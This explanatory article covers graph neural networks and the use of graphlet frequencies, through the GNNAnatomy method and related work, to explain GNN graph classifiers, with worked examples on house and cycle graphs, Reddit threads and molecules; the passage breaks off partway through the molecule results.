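# Graphlet frequencies as explanations of graph neural network classifiers, compared with subgraphs and motifs

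## Graphs, graph neural networks and small patterns

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each joining two nodes. Chemists treat a molecule as a graph by taking its atoms as nodes and its bonds as edges. An online discussion thread becomes a graph if every user is a node and an edge joins any two users who replied to each other. A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph's nodes and edges as input. Depending on the task, it may label each node, predict a missing edge, or classify the whole graph, for example by whether a molecule causes mutations in bacteria.

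Graph classification assigns a class to a whole graph. People who use a graph neural network for this usually want to know which structures in the graph drive its decisions. They can't read this directly from the network, because its internal values are long lists of unlabelled numbers. One approach describes every graph by how often each small connected pattern (a *graphlet*) occurs in it, then finds the patterns whose frequencies vary with the network's output. Other approaches identify a part of one particular input graph, recurring or chemically meaningful building blocks, or patterns taken from the network's own computation. These approaches can give different answers about the same network.

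### From nodes to class probabilities

Ordinary neural networks expect numbers in a fixed arrangement, such as the pixel grid of an image. The nodes of a graph have no fixed order or position, and one node may have two neighbours while another has two hundred. *Introduction to Graph Neural Networks for Machine Learning Engineers* (Tanis, Giannella and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual solution, in which an encoder computes a vector (a list of numbers) for every node and a decoder turns those vectors into a prediction.

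The encoder begins with whatever information the nodes carry. For an atom that might be its chemical element. For an anonymous user in a thread there may be nothing at all, in which case every node starts with the same constant. Then comes *message passing*, in which each node repeatedly updates its vector from the vectors of its neighbours. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, write round $k$ for a node $v$ like this:

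$$a_v^{(k)} = \text{AGGREGATE}^{(k)}\left(\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in \mathcal{N}(v)\}\right), \qquad h_v^{(k)} = \text{COMBINE}^{(k)}\left(h_v^{(k-1)}, a_v^{(k)}\right)$$

Here $h_v^{(k)}$ is the vector of node $v$ after round $k$, and $\mathcal{N}(v)$ is the set of its neighbours. AGGREGATE boils the neighbours' vectors down to one vector, for example by adding them up, and COMBINE merges the result with the node's own previous vector. In the Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN), the design that Xu and colleagues propose, both steps fit on one line:

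$$h_v^{(k)} = \text{MLP}^{(k)}\left((1+\epsilon^{(k)})\, h_v^{(k-1)} + \sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} h_u^{(k-1)}\right)$$

MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a small ordinary neural network, and the number $\epsilon$ sets how much extra weight a node's own vector gets.

For example, without the MLP and with $\epsilon$ set to zero, a node's new value is its old value plus the values of its neighbours. Consider the "house", a square with a triangular roof on top, which has five nodes and six edges. The two nodes where the roof meets the walls have three neighbours each, while the peak and the two floor corners have two each. If every node starts at 1, then after one round the two wall-top nodes are at 4 and the other three are at 3. After the second round, the wall-top nodes are at 14, the peak is at 11 and the floor corners are at 10. The values after one round differ only by number of neighbours,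 but after two rounds the peak and the floor corners also have different values. On a ring of five nodes, every node goes from 1 to 3 to 9, since all five positions are alike. In general, after $k$ rounds a node's vector can depend on everything within $k$ steps of it and on nothing further away.

The network now has a vector for every node, but the task needs one answer for the whole graph. *Pooling* (many papers write "readout") combines the node vectors into a single graph vector. The usual choices are the mean, the sum and the maximum (*Different Statistical Perspectives for Understanding Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks*, 2026), none of which depends on the order of the nodes. Summing the toy values after two rounds gives 59 for the house and 45 for the ring, so a single number is enough to distinguish the two shapes. More complex methods merge nodes into clusters in stages, but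 the gains have been small, and a plain sum or mean remains hard to beat on many graph-classification benchmarks, according to *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026).

The last step turns the graph vector into one score $s_c$ for each class $c$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_j}}$$

With two classes and scores of 2 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12. Training adjusts the weights so that the correct class gets a high probability on the training graphs. *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes this training as end to end, meaning that the message-passing rounds, the readout and the final scoring layer are all tuned together against the same measure of error. Nobody specifies rings or triangles, so if the trained network depends on them, that dependence came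 from training.

These classifiers can be very small. One in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) has three GIN rounds. Every node starts with the value 1 and has 20 numbers after each of the first two rounds and 2 after the last. The network then sums over the nodes and applies a softmax. Trained on 800 synthetic graphs, it classified all 200 test graphs correctly. The network in *GNNAnatomy* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024), which proposes graphlet frequencies as explanations of GNNs, is only a little bigger. It is a graph convolutional network (GCN), an older design that mixes neighbours' vectors with fixed weights. Each of its four rounds produces 20 numbers per node. The network joins these into 80 numbers per node, then takes the maximum over all nodes.

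Xu and colleagues proved that message-passing networks cannot distinguish two graphs that a classical procedure called the Weisfeiler-Lehman test fails to distinguish. These networks therefore cannot detect some structures, regardless of training.

### Subgraphs, graphlets and motifs

A *subgraph* is any selection of a graph's nodes and edges that itself forms a graph. An *induced subgraph* consists of a selection of nodes and every edge of the original graph that joins two of them. In a triangle, for example, two of the edges and their endpoints form a path, which is a subgraph but not an induced one, because an induced subgraph on all three nodes also includes the third edge.

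A *graphlet* is a small connected pattern, counted wherever it occurs as an induced subgraph. (A graph is connected if one can get from any node to any other along its edges.) With three nodes there are only two graphlets, the path and the triangle. With four nodes there are six:

- the path
- the star, with one centre and three arms
- the 4-cycle, which is a plain square
- the triangle with a tail
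- the square with one diagonal
- the complete graph, which has all six possible edges

There are 21 graphlets with five nodes, which brings the total to 29. Six-node graphlets would add another 112, and Lu and colleagues stop at five nodes by default, partly because they think nobody could interpret or tell apart that many shapes.

The word *motif* is more ambiguous, because people use it in at least two senses. In network biology, a motif is a pattern that appears far more often in a real network than in comparable random graphs, as judged by a statistical test. In chemistry-oriented work, a motif is a substructure that is meaningful to a specialist, such as a benzene ring or a nitro group, however common it is. Neither sense is the same as "graphlet". A triangle is a graphlet even if a given network contains none, but it is a motif in the statistical sense only if the network contains far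 more triangles than comparable random graphs do.

Raw graphlet counts mostly reflect size, since a big graph has more of nearly everything. Lu and colleagues therefore use the *graphlet frequency*, the share of a graph's connected induced subgraphs of a given size that have a given shape. For a graphlet $g$ in a graph $G$:

$$f_g(G) = \frac{\#(g \text{ in } G)}{\sum_{g'} \#(g' \text{ in } G)}$$

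The sum in the denominator runs over all graphlets $g'$ with the same number of nodes as $g$. The two three-node frequencies therefore add up to 1, as do the six four-node frequencies and the 21 five-node ones (provided the graph has any connected subgraphs of that size). Concatenated, these 29 numbers are the whole description of the graph. The description doesn't include where in the graph a triangle sits or which atoms make it up.

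### Counting the house and the 5-cycle by hand

The house has five nodes, so there are ten ways to choose three of them. Six of those choices induce a path, one induces a triangle (the roof), and the remaining three aren't counted because they induce disconnected subgraphs. The frequencies are therefore 6/7 for the path and 1/7 for the triangle.

Removing one node of the house at a time gives its four-node graphlets. Removing the peak leaves a square, or 4-cycle. Removing either wall-top node leaves a path, and removing either floor corner leaves a triangle with a tail. The house therefore contains one 4-cycle, two four-node paths and two triangles with a tail. In a ring of five nodes, or 5-cycle, any three consecutive nodes form a path, and removing any single node leaves a four-node path.

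| Graphlet | House: count | House: frequency | 5-cycle: count | 5-cycle: frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-node path | 6 | 6/7 | 5 | 1 |
| Triangle | 1 | 1/7 | 0 | 0 |
| Four-node path | 2 | 2/5 | 5 | 1 |
| 4-cycle | 1 | 1/5 | 0 | 0 |
| Triangle with a tail | 2 | 2/5 | 0 | 0 |
| House | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5-cycle | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The house has six induced three-node paths. Counting every pair of edges that share a node would give nine, because the roof would count as three paths as well as a triangle.

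Removing the edge between the two wall-top nodes, which is both the top of the square and the base of the roof, turns the house into a 5-cycle. That edge accounts for every difference in the table. The frequencies don't vary independently, because any graph that contains a house also contains a triangle, a 4-cycle and two triangles with tails. So on such graphs, a classifier that responds to any one of these shapes will appear to respond to all of them.

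### Where graphlets come from

Graphlets were first used in biology, to compare large networks of interacting proteins. In 2004 Pržulj, Corneil and Jurisica, in *Modeling Interactome*, introduced the term for small connected networks, choosing it to avoid confusion with motifs. They wanted to know which kind of random graph best resembles real protein networks. They counted all 29 graphlets in networks from yeast and fruit fly and in several random models, then added up the differences between the logarithms of the relative frequencies. They took logarithms because some graphlets are thousands of times more common than others and would otherwise dominate the comparison. Random geometric graphs, which join points that lie close together in space, were an order of magnitude closer to the higher-confidence networks than the scale-free model, then the popular choice. The larger fruit fly network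 was closer to the scale-free model. They attributed this to noise in its data.

Pržulj and colleagues define frequency slightly differently from Lu and colleagues, dividing each count by the total over all 29 graphlets, whatever their size. The house contains 13 connected induced subgraphs of three to five nodes, so its triangle frequency would be 1/13 under this definition and 1/7 under that of Lu and colleagues.

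Pržulj (2007) introduced a more detailed measure in *Biological Network Comparison Using Graphlet Degree Distribution*. A node's degree is the number of edges that touch it. Pržulj extended this idea to count the triangles that touch the node, the three-node paths that touch it at an end, those that touch it in the middle, and so on. Including the single edge, there are 30 graphlets with 73 distinct positions. Pržulj also gave a reason to look beyond motifs, because a method that keeps only over-represented patterns ignores the rare and average ones, and two networks may well differ in those.

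Shervashidze, Vishwanathan and colleagues (2009) applied the idea to machine learning in *Efficient graphlet kernels for large graph comparison*. They scored the similarity of two graphs by multiplying their frequency vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. A standard classification algorithm can sort graphs into classes using only this kind of score, known as a kernel. They also counted disconnected patterns, which gives 11 patterns of size four instead of six, so numbers from the kernel literature don't always match those above.

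A graph with 1,000 nodes has about eight trillion sets of five nodes, too many to examine one by one. Shervashidze and colleagues showed that a random sample is enough to estimate how often each pattern occurs. For four-node patterns, 8,497 samples are enough to keep the sum of the absolute errors in the estimated distribution within 0.05 with 95% confidence, and the number of samples needed doesn't grow with the size of the graph.

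All of this work uses graphlets to describe the graphs themselves. A graphlet explanation of a GNN instead makes a claim about the GNN's behaviour, and two descriptions that fit the data equally well can differ in how well they fit that behaviour.

### Explaining one prediction or a whole class

An *instance-level explanation* concerns one prediction. For a molecule that the network classified as mutagenic, it might highlight one nitrogen and two oxygens. A *model-level explanation* describes how the network treats a whole class, for example that graphs with many copies of a certain pattern tend to be assigned to it. An instance-level explanation is specific enough to check against the graph it concerns, but it may not apply to other graphs. Model-level explanations generalise, but they are wrong about some individual cases.

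The boundary is a bit blurry in practice. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, objected that explainers that start afresh on every graph give no overall picture of the model. Their method, PGExplainer, trains one explainer network on many graphs, which they describe as giving it a global view. But each explanation is still a set of marked edges in one input graph. Graphlet frequencies give a more global explanation. Lu and colleagues fit them across a whole dataset and report a pattern for each class, or for a group of graphs that the user selects.

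### Three datasets

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from three collections of graphs.

BA-2Motifs is a synthetic dataset in which each graph is a random base with one extra piece attached. The base comes from the Barabási–Albert model, in which new nodes are more likely to attach to nodes that already have many edges. The extra piece is a house in half the graphs and a 5-cycle in the other half, and it determines the class. "Motif" here means this extra piece. Luo and colleagues introduced the dataset to test PGExplainer, and it is useful because the correct explanation is known. The version in the widely used library PyTorch Geometric (*torch_geometric.datasets.BA2MotifDataset*) has 1,000 graphs, although *MotifExplainer* (2022) gives the number as 800.

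The graphs average 25 nodes and 25.48 edges, according to *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (2024). A connected graph on 25 nodes needs at least 24 edges, or 25 if it contains a 5-cycle and 26 if it contains a house. The average of those last two, 25.5, is so close to the reported figure that the random base can have practically no cycles, and a triangle anywhere in the graph almost certainly belongs to a house. The triangle is still a weak signal, because its frequency in a graph with 25 nodes, 26 edges and a single triangle is at most 1/27, compared with 1/7 in the house on its own.

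The same source reports test accuracies of 100% for a GIN and 97% for a GCN, but only 41% for a graph attention network, which is worse than random guessing. The graph attention network probably does poorly because all nodes start with identical vectors, and taking a weighted average of identical vectors, as attention does, gives the same vector.

MUTAG contains 188 molecules, labelled by whether they cause mutations in the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*. The molecules come from a 1991 study of aromatic and heteroaromatic nitro compounds, so carbon rings and nitro groups are common in both classes. Lu and colleagues remove the atom types and give every node the same initial value, which leaves only the shape of the molecule. A nitro group then becomes a node attached to two nodes that have no other edges. *MotifExplainer* and *DAG Matters! GFlowNets Enhanced Explainer For Graph Neural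 Networks* (2023) both use the name "MUTAG" for a different dataset of 4,337 molecules, also known as Mutagenicity. The quickest way to tell which dataset a paper uses is to check the number of graphs.

Reddit-Binary holds 2,000 Reddit threads, each labelled as either question-and-answer or discussion. Nodes represent users and edges represent interactions between them, and the graphs don't include the text of the posts. Some graphs are so large that Lu and colleagues split them into communities, groups of densely linked users, and counted graphlets only within each community, so the frequencies for this dataset are approximate. Unlike datasets with planted patterns or established chemistry, Reddit-Binary has no known correct explanation against which to check explanations of a classifier.

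## The case for graphlet frequencies

When chemists say that a six-atom carbon ring can make a molecule mutagenic, they mean a kind of structure, wherever it occurs. Most GNN explainers instead mark part of one molecule, which may happen to contain such a ring. Lu and colleagues built GNNAnatomy to identify the general structure and to let users examine why it was chosen over others of similar shape. Users can't make that comparison when a method returns a single subgraph, but they can when it scores all 29 graphlets, because the list includes the alternatives.

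Soós, Güven and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument in *Determining motif explanations for learning on graphs*, where "motif" means any pattern at all, a looser sense than either described above. They suggest that an explanatory subgraph of arbitrary shape may mean less to a reader than a pattern that recurs inside it. Naming the pattern breaks the subgraph into parts and shortens the explanation, since one small shape stands for all its copies. But a pattern that is quick to name can still point at most of the graph. In a pilot on molecules tested for activity against HIV, they picked two patterns arbitrarily and marked every copy of each. The copies of the first covered just over half of a molecule's edges on average.

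### One vocabulary for molecules and threads

The 29 graphlets are the same for a molecule and a Reddit thread, whereas patterns taken from a chemist's list of functional groups, a statistical test or a search algorithm tie the explanation to a field or a procedure. Graphlets also make it easy to tell whether two explanations agree. If one explainer marks a ring with an extra edge and another marks the same ring with an edge missing, it's unclear whether they have found the same pattern. Every connected set of five nodes, by contrast, matches exactly one of the 21 five-node graphlets.

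Lu and colleagues also favour graphlets because people can recognise shapes this small and tell them apart at a glance. But some important structures are bigger. For MUTAG, they added the six-node ring by hand because chemists had already linked it to mutagenicity. Users can likewise add any other pattern they suspect is important. Lu and colleagues argue that even without the addition, there would be hints of the ring in the data, because a graph that contains a bigger pattern also contains its smaller parts.

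This argument doesn't work well for the six-node ring. Any three, four or five connected nodes of the ring form a path, so a bare six-node ring and a bare six-node chain have the same 29 frequencies. In a real molecule, atoms attached to the ring produce other graphlets, but so do atoms attached to a chain. The fixed vocabulary therefore has to be supplemented with domain knowledge in the case that Lu and colleagues use to motivate it.

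### A description that comes straight from the data

GNNAnatomy uses a *surrogate*, a simpler model trained to reproduce the network's outputs and then interpreted in its place. A surrogate needs an input that people can understand. For an image classifier, that could be a list of which image patches are visible, but it's much less obvious how to simplify a graph. Many explainers of other kinds attach a value between 0 and 1 to every edge. Lu and colleagues find these values hard to interpret, because an edge in a real graph is either present or absent. Graphlet frequencies avoid this problem because they are computed from the original graphs, without masking any edges, and each of the 29 numbers has a plain meaning.

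Work in chemistry gives some reason to think that descriptions of this kind keep enough information. Linear models built on counts of molecular graphlets predict chemical properties about as accurately as the best opaque methods. However, those graphlets have labelled atoms, unlike the ones in GNNAnatomy.

Graphlet frequencies can also be used to explain the network's output on any set of graphs, large or small. Every graph has the same 29 frequencies, so a user can choose a set and check which frequencies vary with the output within it. A single explanation for a whole class would hide differences between its members. For example, a nitro group alone may be enough to mark some molecules as mutagenic, while others need a carbon ring, or both.

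### Pattern size and network depth

The *diameter* of a graph is the greatest distance between any two of its nodes, counted in edges. Among graphlets with up to five nodes, the five-node path has the largest diameter, 4. Lu and colleagues therefore give their network four message-passing rounds, enough for information to travel from one end of the path to the other. They also pass the output of every round to the classifier, so that five-node structures from the last round don't dominate smaller ones. They count only connected patterns because messages travel only along edges.

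Two rounds of message passing are enough to combine information from all five nodes of a path, because the middle node is two steps from each end. Four rounds reach well beyond a graphlet and may cover most of a 25-node graph. The match in size makes it plausible that the network responds to five-node patterns, but it doesn't rule out a response to something larger. Pooling also combines nodes from distant parts of the graph. A network could respond to a nitro group at one end of a molecule together with a ring at the other, and no small connected pattern represents that combination.

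### GNNAnatomy in September 2024

Lu and colleagues have published more than one version of the method. The September 2024 version ranks graphlets by correlation and uses a surrogate only to test the result.

The method starts with a trained GCN. Lu and colleagues chose a GCN because it applies the same learned weights across the whole graph, so identical substructures count the same wherever they are. This matters because graphlet frequencies leave out location. The surroundings still have some effect, because a triangle next to a hub receives different messages than one on the fringe does. In this version, each node's input is its degree, encoded as a list of zeros with a single 1.

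GNNAnatomy then computes the 29 frequencies of every graph and draws each graph as a point on a *projection map*. The horizontal position comes from the network's 80-number vector for the graph, and the vertical position comes from the 29 frequencies. The method reduces each set of numbers to its first principal component, a single number that gives the graph's position along the direction in which the graphs vary most.

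The user draws a loop around a group of points, and can restrict the group to graphs that the network classified with high confidence. If the two classes in the group lie far apart both horizontally and vertically, the network distinguishes them and their graphlet frequencies differ clearly, so the user has an obvious structural difference to investigate. If they are apart horizontally but overlap vertically, the network distinguishes graphs with similar graphlet frequencies, and the user has to look for a subtler difference. A loop around all the points gives a model-level explanation, and a loop around very few gives something close to an instance-level one.

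Each axis of the map keeps only one number per graph, so graphs that overlap on the map may differ clearly in some other direction. A user who picks a group because the network's vectors and the graphlet frequencies both separate its classes should expect some graphlet to correlate strongly with the output. A high correlation within such a group is therefore weaker evidence than the same correlation in a group chosen in advance.

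For the selected graphs, GNNAnatomy ranks the graphlets by Spearman's correlation between each graphlet's frequency and the network's probability for one of the two classes. Spearman's correlation compares rankings. If there are $n$ graphs without ties, and $d_i$ is the difference between graph $i$'s rank by frequency and its rank by probability, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

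Suppose that four graphs have triangle frequencies of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.10, and that the network gives them probabilities of 0.05, 0.60, 0.90 and 0.95 for the house class. Both put the graphs in the same order, so Spearman's $\rho$ is 1. Pearson's correlation, which measures how close the points are to a straight line, is only 0.67. Lu and colleagues chose Spearman's because they had no reason to expect a straight line. Graphlets are ranked by the absolute value of $\rho$, and its sign shows which class the graphlet goes with.

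Spearman's correlation also has limits. It measures one graphlet at a time, so it can miss a case where two graphlets matter only in combination. It is also near zero if the network gives a class a higher probability when a graphlet's frequency is low or high but not in between. Ties lower its maximum. If a graphlet is absent from every graph in one of two equally large classes, the correlation can't exceed about 0.94, even when the graphlet separates the classes perfectly (assuming the network gives every graph a different probability).

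The user then picks a graphlet from the ranking and sees a scatterplot of its frequency against the network's output. Up to nine example graphs from each class appear alongside, with copies of the graphlet highlighted one at a time. The highlighting restores some of the location information that the frequencies leave out.

A strong correlation doesn't show that the prediction would change without the graphlet. To estimate that, Lu and colleagues set the graphlet's frequency to zero, adjust the frequencies that depend on it, and see how the output changes. The GCN can't take frequencies as input, so they train a surrogate that can. Its encoder passes the 29 frequencies through two layers of 20 units each to a bottleneck of 10. A linear layer and a softmax then produce two class probabilities. The bottleneck makes it harder for the surrogate to memorise individual graphs.

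The *decoder* reconstructs the GCN's vector for the graph from those 10 numbers, using two more layers of 20. It also receives some outputs directly from the encoder's layers. The GCN's trained classification layer, which stays fixed, turns the reconstructed vector into probabilities.

Training alternates between the encoder, which learns to match the GCN's probabilities, and the decoder, which learns to match both the probabilities and the GCN's vector. Lu and colleagues include the vector because two models can produce the same probabilities from very different internal values, and they want the surrogate to resemble the GCN internally as well.

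### The linear version of June 2025

The encoder alone has 1,200 weights, not counting constants, so interpreting the surrogate would be nearly as hard as interpreting the network. The version of June 2025 replaces it with a single linear layer followed by a softmax. For two classes that takes 58 weights, one for each graphlet and class. Written out, with $w_{c,g}$ for the weight of graphlet $g$ in class $c$ and $b_c$ for a constant, the score of class $c$ is:

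$$z_c(G) = b_c + \sum_g w_{c,g}\, f_g(G) $$

The surrogate learns to predict the network's probabilities rather than the true labels, because an explanation of the network's behaviour has to include its mistakes. If the network gives a harmless molecule a 0.9 probability of being mutagenic, the surrogate's target for that molecule is 0.9.

The explanation now comes from the surrogate itself. Each graphlet gets an *activation* for each class, and the graphlet with the highest activation becomes the explanation for that class. In a linear layer, what a graphlet adds to a class score is its weight multiplied by its frequency:

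$$a_{c,g}(G) = w_{c,g}\, f_g(G)$$

One can average this product over a set of graphs. Consider the house and the 5-cycle again, on their own and with only the three-node graphlets. Suppose the weights for the house class are 1 for the path and 4 for the triangle. In the house, the path has a frequency of 6/7 and the triangle 1/7, so the products are about 0.86 and 0.57. The path has the larger product, although the triangle has four times its weight, because the path is six times as common.

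If the weights for the cycle class are 1 for the path and 0 for the triangle, the path has the highest product in that class too. Both classes would then get the same explanation, which would not show how the surrogate tells them apart.

This is where the *contrasting explanation* is useful. It names the graphlet that most separates two classes within a chosen set of graphs. A linear surrogate makes such comparisons straightforward, because the difference between the two class scores is a sum with one term for each graphlet. Let $\bar f_{g,1}$ and $\bar f_{g,0}$ be the average frequencies of graphlet $g$ among the chosen graphs of class 1 and class 0. The average gap between the classes in $z_1 - z_0$ is then

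$$\Delta = \sum_g (w_{1,g} - w_{0,g})(\bar f_{g,1} - \bar f_{g,0})$$

In the example, with the house as class 1, the path contributes nothing because its weight is the same for both classes. The triangle contributes 4 × 1/7, or about 0.57, which is the whole gap. If the user selects other graphs, the weights can stay the same while the average frequencies change, so a different graphlet may contribute the most. A graphlet that matters for the whole dataset may contribute nothing within a group of graphs if its frequency is about the same in all of them.

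The 2025 version also reports *auxiliary graphlets*, whose frequencies have a Pearson correlation above 0.5 with that of the main graphlet. They show the user which shapes tend to become more or less frequent together, as a triangle and a triangle with a tail usually do. But a threshold on positive correlation misses the important case of the two three-node graphlets, the path and the triangle. Their frequencies add up to 1, so their correlation is exactly −1, and neither would be listed as auxiliary to the other even though each frequency can be calculated from the other.

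A linear layer is easier to read than an encoder and decoder, but it can represent less. For example, it can't express that triangles matter only in graphs with few stars. Its weights may also be readable but wrong, because different weights can produce the same predictions when the frequencies overlap this much.

### What counting costs

Lu and colleagues give figures for one graph with 94 nodes and 222 edges. The table compares the number of connected subgraphs of a given size they obtained from it with the number of ways to choose that many nodes.

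| Nodes | Ways to choose them | Connected subgraphs | Possible graphlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 134,044 | 1,106 | 2 |
| 4 | 3,049,501 | 15,113 | 6 |
| 5 | 54,891,018 | 172,127 | 21 |

Only about 0.3% of the five-node sets are connected, so growing connected subgraphs outwards from each node saves a great deal of work by skipping the rest. Each extra node still multiplies the number of connected subgraphs by more than ten, and the program has to check which graphlet each of the 172,127 subgraphs matches. It only has to do this once for each dataset, whichever network the user wants to explain.

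*Preserving the Motif-Relevant Structure in Graph Neural Networks* (Kunst, Schwenker and Kestler, 2026) gives the general bound as $O(n d^{k-1})$ for graphlets of $k$ nodes in a graph with $n$ nodes and maximum degree $d$. Lu and colleagues originally justified sampling by calling exact counting NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. That is true if the pattern can be any size, but with the size fixed at five, the bound grows only in proportion to $nd^4$. In practice, the difficulty comes from nodes with very many neighbours. If 400 users reply to the same post, there are over a billion ways to choose four of them, and each choice forms a connected five-node subgraph with the original poster.

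Reddit-Binary has many threads like this. In the 2024 version, Lu and colleagues dealt with the problem by keeping only the 554 of 2,000 graphs that had fewer than 100 nodes. Of these, 453 were discussions and only 101 were question-and-answer threads, although the full dataset has equal numbers of both. They also trained the GCN on this reduced set, so the difficulty of counting affected which network they could explain.

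The 2025 version allows larger threads by splitting them into communities with the Louvain method. This method moves nodes between groups as long as doing so increases the share of edges inside groups relative to the share expected by chance. Splitting helps less with a pure star, because users who replied only to the hub usually end up in the hub's community.

Random sampling would also save time, but Lu and colleagues tried it for the 2024 version and found that it made the frequencies too imprecise. The guarantee that Shervashidze and colleagues proved for a few thousand samples limits only the total error over all patterns, so a total error of 0.05 still allows an estimate of zero for a pattern whose true frequency is 0.025. In BA-2Motifs, the pattern that matters can easily be that rare. If a house graph in that dataset has a single triangle and one node with eight neighbours, the triangle's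 frequency is at most 1/46, or about 0.022.

There are also exact methods that avoid listing every subgraph. *Combinatorial algorithm for counting small induced graphs and orbits* (2016) sets up linear equations that relate the counts to each other, so that a program can count some patterns directly and calculate the rest. The simplest relation of this kind involves pairs of edges that share a node. A node of degree $d_v$ has $d_v(d_v-1)/2$ such pairs. Each induced three-node path contains one pair and each triangle contains three, so

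$$\sum_v \frac{d_v(d_v-1)}{2} = \#\text{paths} + 3 \times \#\text{triangles}$$

The house has nine pairs, and its one triangle accounts for three of them. That leaves six paths, the number found earlier by hand. Anyone who knows the degrees and the number of triangles can calculate the number of paths without searching for them. Even with methods like this, counting graphlets in large biological networks can take hours or days, according to Kunst and colleagues.

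*Optimising orbit counting of arbitrary order by equation selection* explains that the five-node limit was originally set by computing power. Later work went beyond it, so for molecules and other small graphs, computing time alone is no longer a good reason to stop at five. A better reason is the number of shapes. Kunst and colleagues put the number of distinct node positions within graphlets at more than two million for nine nodes, and a ranked list that long would be useless as an explanation.

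### Other explainers built on graphlets and orbits

GNNAnatomy starts with a fixed set of patterns and looks for those that vary with the output. *Determining graphlet explanations for machine learning on graphs* (Soós, Nápoles and colleagues, August 2025) instead searches for a pattern directly, using a genetic algorithm that keeps a pool of candidate explanations and repeatedly recombines and alters the better ones. A candidate scores well if the part of the graph covered by its copies is small and is enough to preserve the prediction, and if the rest of the graph carries little of the prediction.

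Soós and colleagues object to choosing patterns by how often they occur, because a common pattern may have nothing to do with the learning task. This objection applies more to motifs in the statistical sense than to GNNAnatomy, which uses frequencies to describe graphs but ranks the graphlets by their relation to the network's output. Their search can find a six-node ring without anyone having suggested it, but it doesn't score every graphlet on a fixed list. Its matches also don't have to be induced, so a three-node path can match inside a triangle, and its "graphlets" differ slightly from the ones counted above. Soós and colleagues tested the method with three networks on two synthetic datasets.

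Explaining the classification of single nodes requires a different description, because all nodes in a graph share the same 29 frequencies. Lu and colleagues suggest, as future work, using the share of a graphlet's copies that contain the node. In the house, the peak is in two of the six three-node paths, and each other node is in four. These shares distinguish the peak from the other nodes, but not the wall-top nodes from the floor corners.

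Counting positions within the graphlet solves this. Each wall-top node is in the middle of two of its four paths and at the end of two, whereas each floor corner is in the middle of one and at the end of three. These positions are called *orbits*, and Pržulj counted them in 2007. Explainers for node classification have since used them too. They break a trained network's weights down into contributions from a fixed set of orbits and give each node a score for each orbit.

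*Beyond Message Passing* (2026) proposes replacing the network with a classifier that is readable from the start. For node classification, the classifier divides a node's neighbourhood into orbits and puts them in a fixed order according to their structure. For each orbit, it records whether the node belongs to it, how many nodes the orbit contains and the average of their features. A linear rule then assigns the class. Because the readable model makes the predictions itself, there is no gap between a surrogate and the model it imitates. However, this approach can't explain a GNN that is already trained.

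## What graphlet explanations found on threads, molecules and synthetic graphs

Lu and colleagues applied GNNAnatomy to Reddit threads, molecules and synthetic graphs in three versions of their work, from June 2024, September 2024 and June 2025. In both 2024 versions, the network they explained took each node's degree as its input. In the 2025 version, every node started with the same constant, so the network could learn about structure only by passing messages along the edges.

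The comparison with other explainers uses results from those explainers' original papers instead of rerunning them on the same network. Disagreements may therefore come from differences in the network, data or node features.

### Reddit threads

In the 2024 experiments, the network correctly classified 95.49% of the 554 threads with fewer than 100 nodes, but labelling every thread "discussion" would have been correct for 81.8% of them.

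Lu and colleagues first selected a group of threads in which the two classes differed clearly in both their graphlet frequencies and the network's vectors. The top-ranked graphlet was a branched star, which has three arms, one of them with an extra node. Its frequency had a Spearman correlation of −0.74 with the network's probability for the question-and-answer class, so the network tended to classify threads with relatively many branched stars as discussions. This makes sense because the shape appears when one user interacts with three others and one of those three interacts with a fifth user.

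They then selected threads with similar graphlet frequencies, to look for subtler differences. In the top graphlet for these threads, two nodes both connect to the same three others. The September version gives its correlation with the question-and-answer class as 0.6677, and the June version gives 0.6838. This shape fits a thread in which two people answer the same questioners.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the network relies on branching to classify most threads and on the two-hub pattern when branching doesn't separate the classes. They suggest turning this into a decision tree that lists the patterns in the order the network uses them. But the branched star could lose first place in one group of threads even if the network treated both groups the same way. Selecting threads with similar frequencies narrows the range of the frequencies that vary most across the dataset, and a correlation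 usually shrinks when one of its variables hardly varies.

It's also hard to tell here whether the explanation reflects the network or the data. In the first group, the branched star's frequency separates the classes so well that, according to Lu and colleagues, it alone might match the network's accuracy. Any accurate classifier's outputs would then correlate with this frequency, whatever the classifier relied on.

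The 2025 results are similar, with a branched star for discussions and a bipartite pattern for question-and-answer threads. In a bipartite graph, the nodes fall into two groups and edges only join nodes in different groups. Here the groups are the hubs and the users who interact with them. This version used constant inputs and included larger threads, so the patterns don't depend on giving the network node degrees as inputs or on leaving out every large thread.

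Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) had already described something similar in *GNNExplainer*. Their method marks a small part of one input graph as the explanation. In question-and-answer threads, it marked two or three high-degree nodes connected to many low-degree ones, which they interpret as a few experts answering many questions. In discussions, it marked tree-like patterns, which they interpret as reactions to a single topic.

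Lu and colleagues represent GNNExplainer's discussion pattern as a plain star with three arms, and object that this star is also common in question-and-answer threads. They point out that their own branched star doesn't occur in a typical question-and-answer thread. However, the thread they show as typical is the one with the lowest frequency of branched stars, so its lack of them isn't independent evidence. A less tidy thread with two hubs easily contains a branched star. If one hub has two contacts of its own and shares a third with the other hub, those three users and the two hubs form one, provided no other edges connect them.

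They also count it as an advantage that no set of five nodes can match both of their explanations, but this is true of any two different five-node graphlets, even two unrelated to the classes. The better argument for the branched star is that its extra node can represent a reply to a reply, which a three-armed star can't.

### From paths to rings in molecules

The June 2024 version used the larger collection of 4,337 molecules. The network reached 76.67% accuracy with degrees as its only node features. Lu and colleagues left out the non-mutagenic molecules and looked for structural differences among the mutagenic ones that were associated with differences in the network's output.

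The two top-ranked graphlets were the five-node path and the four-node path. The frequency of the five-node path had a correlation of only −0.33 with the probability of the non-mutagenic class, so molecules in which it was more frequent were somewhat more likely to be classified as mutagenic.

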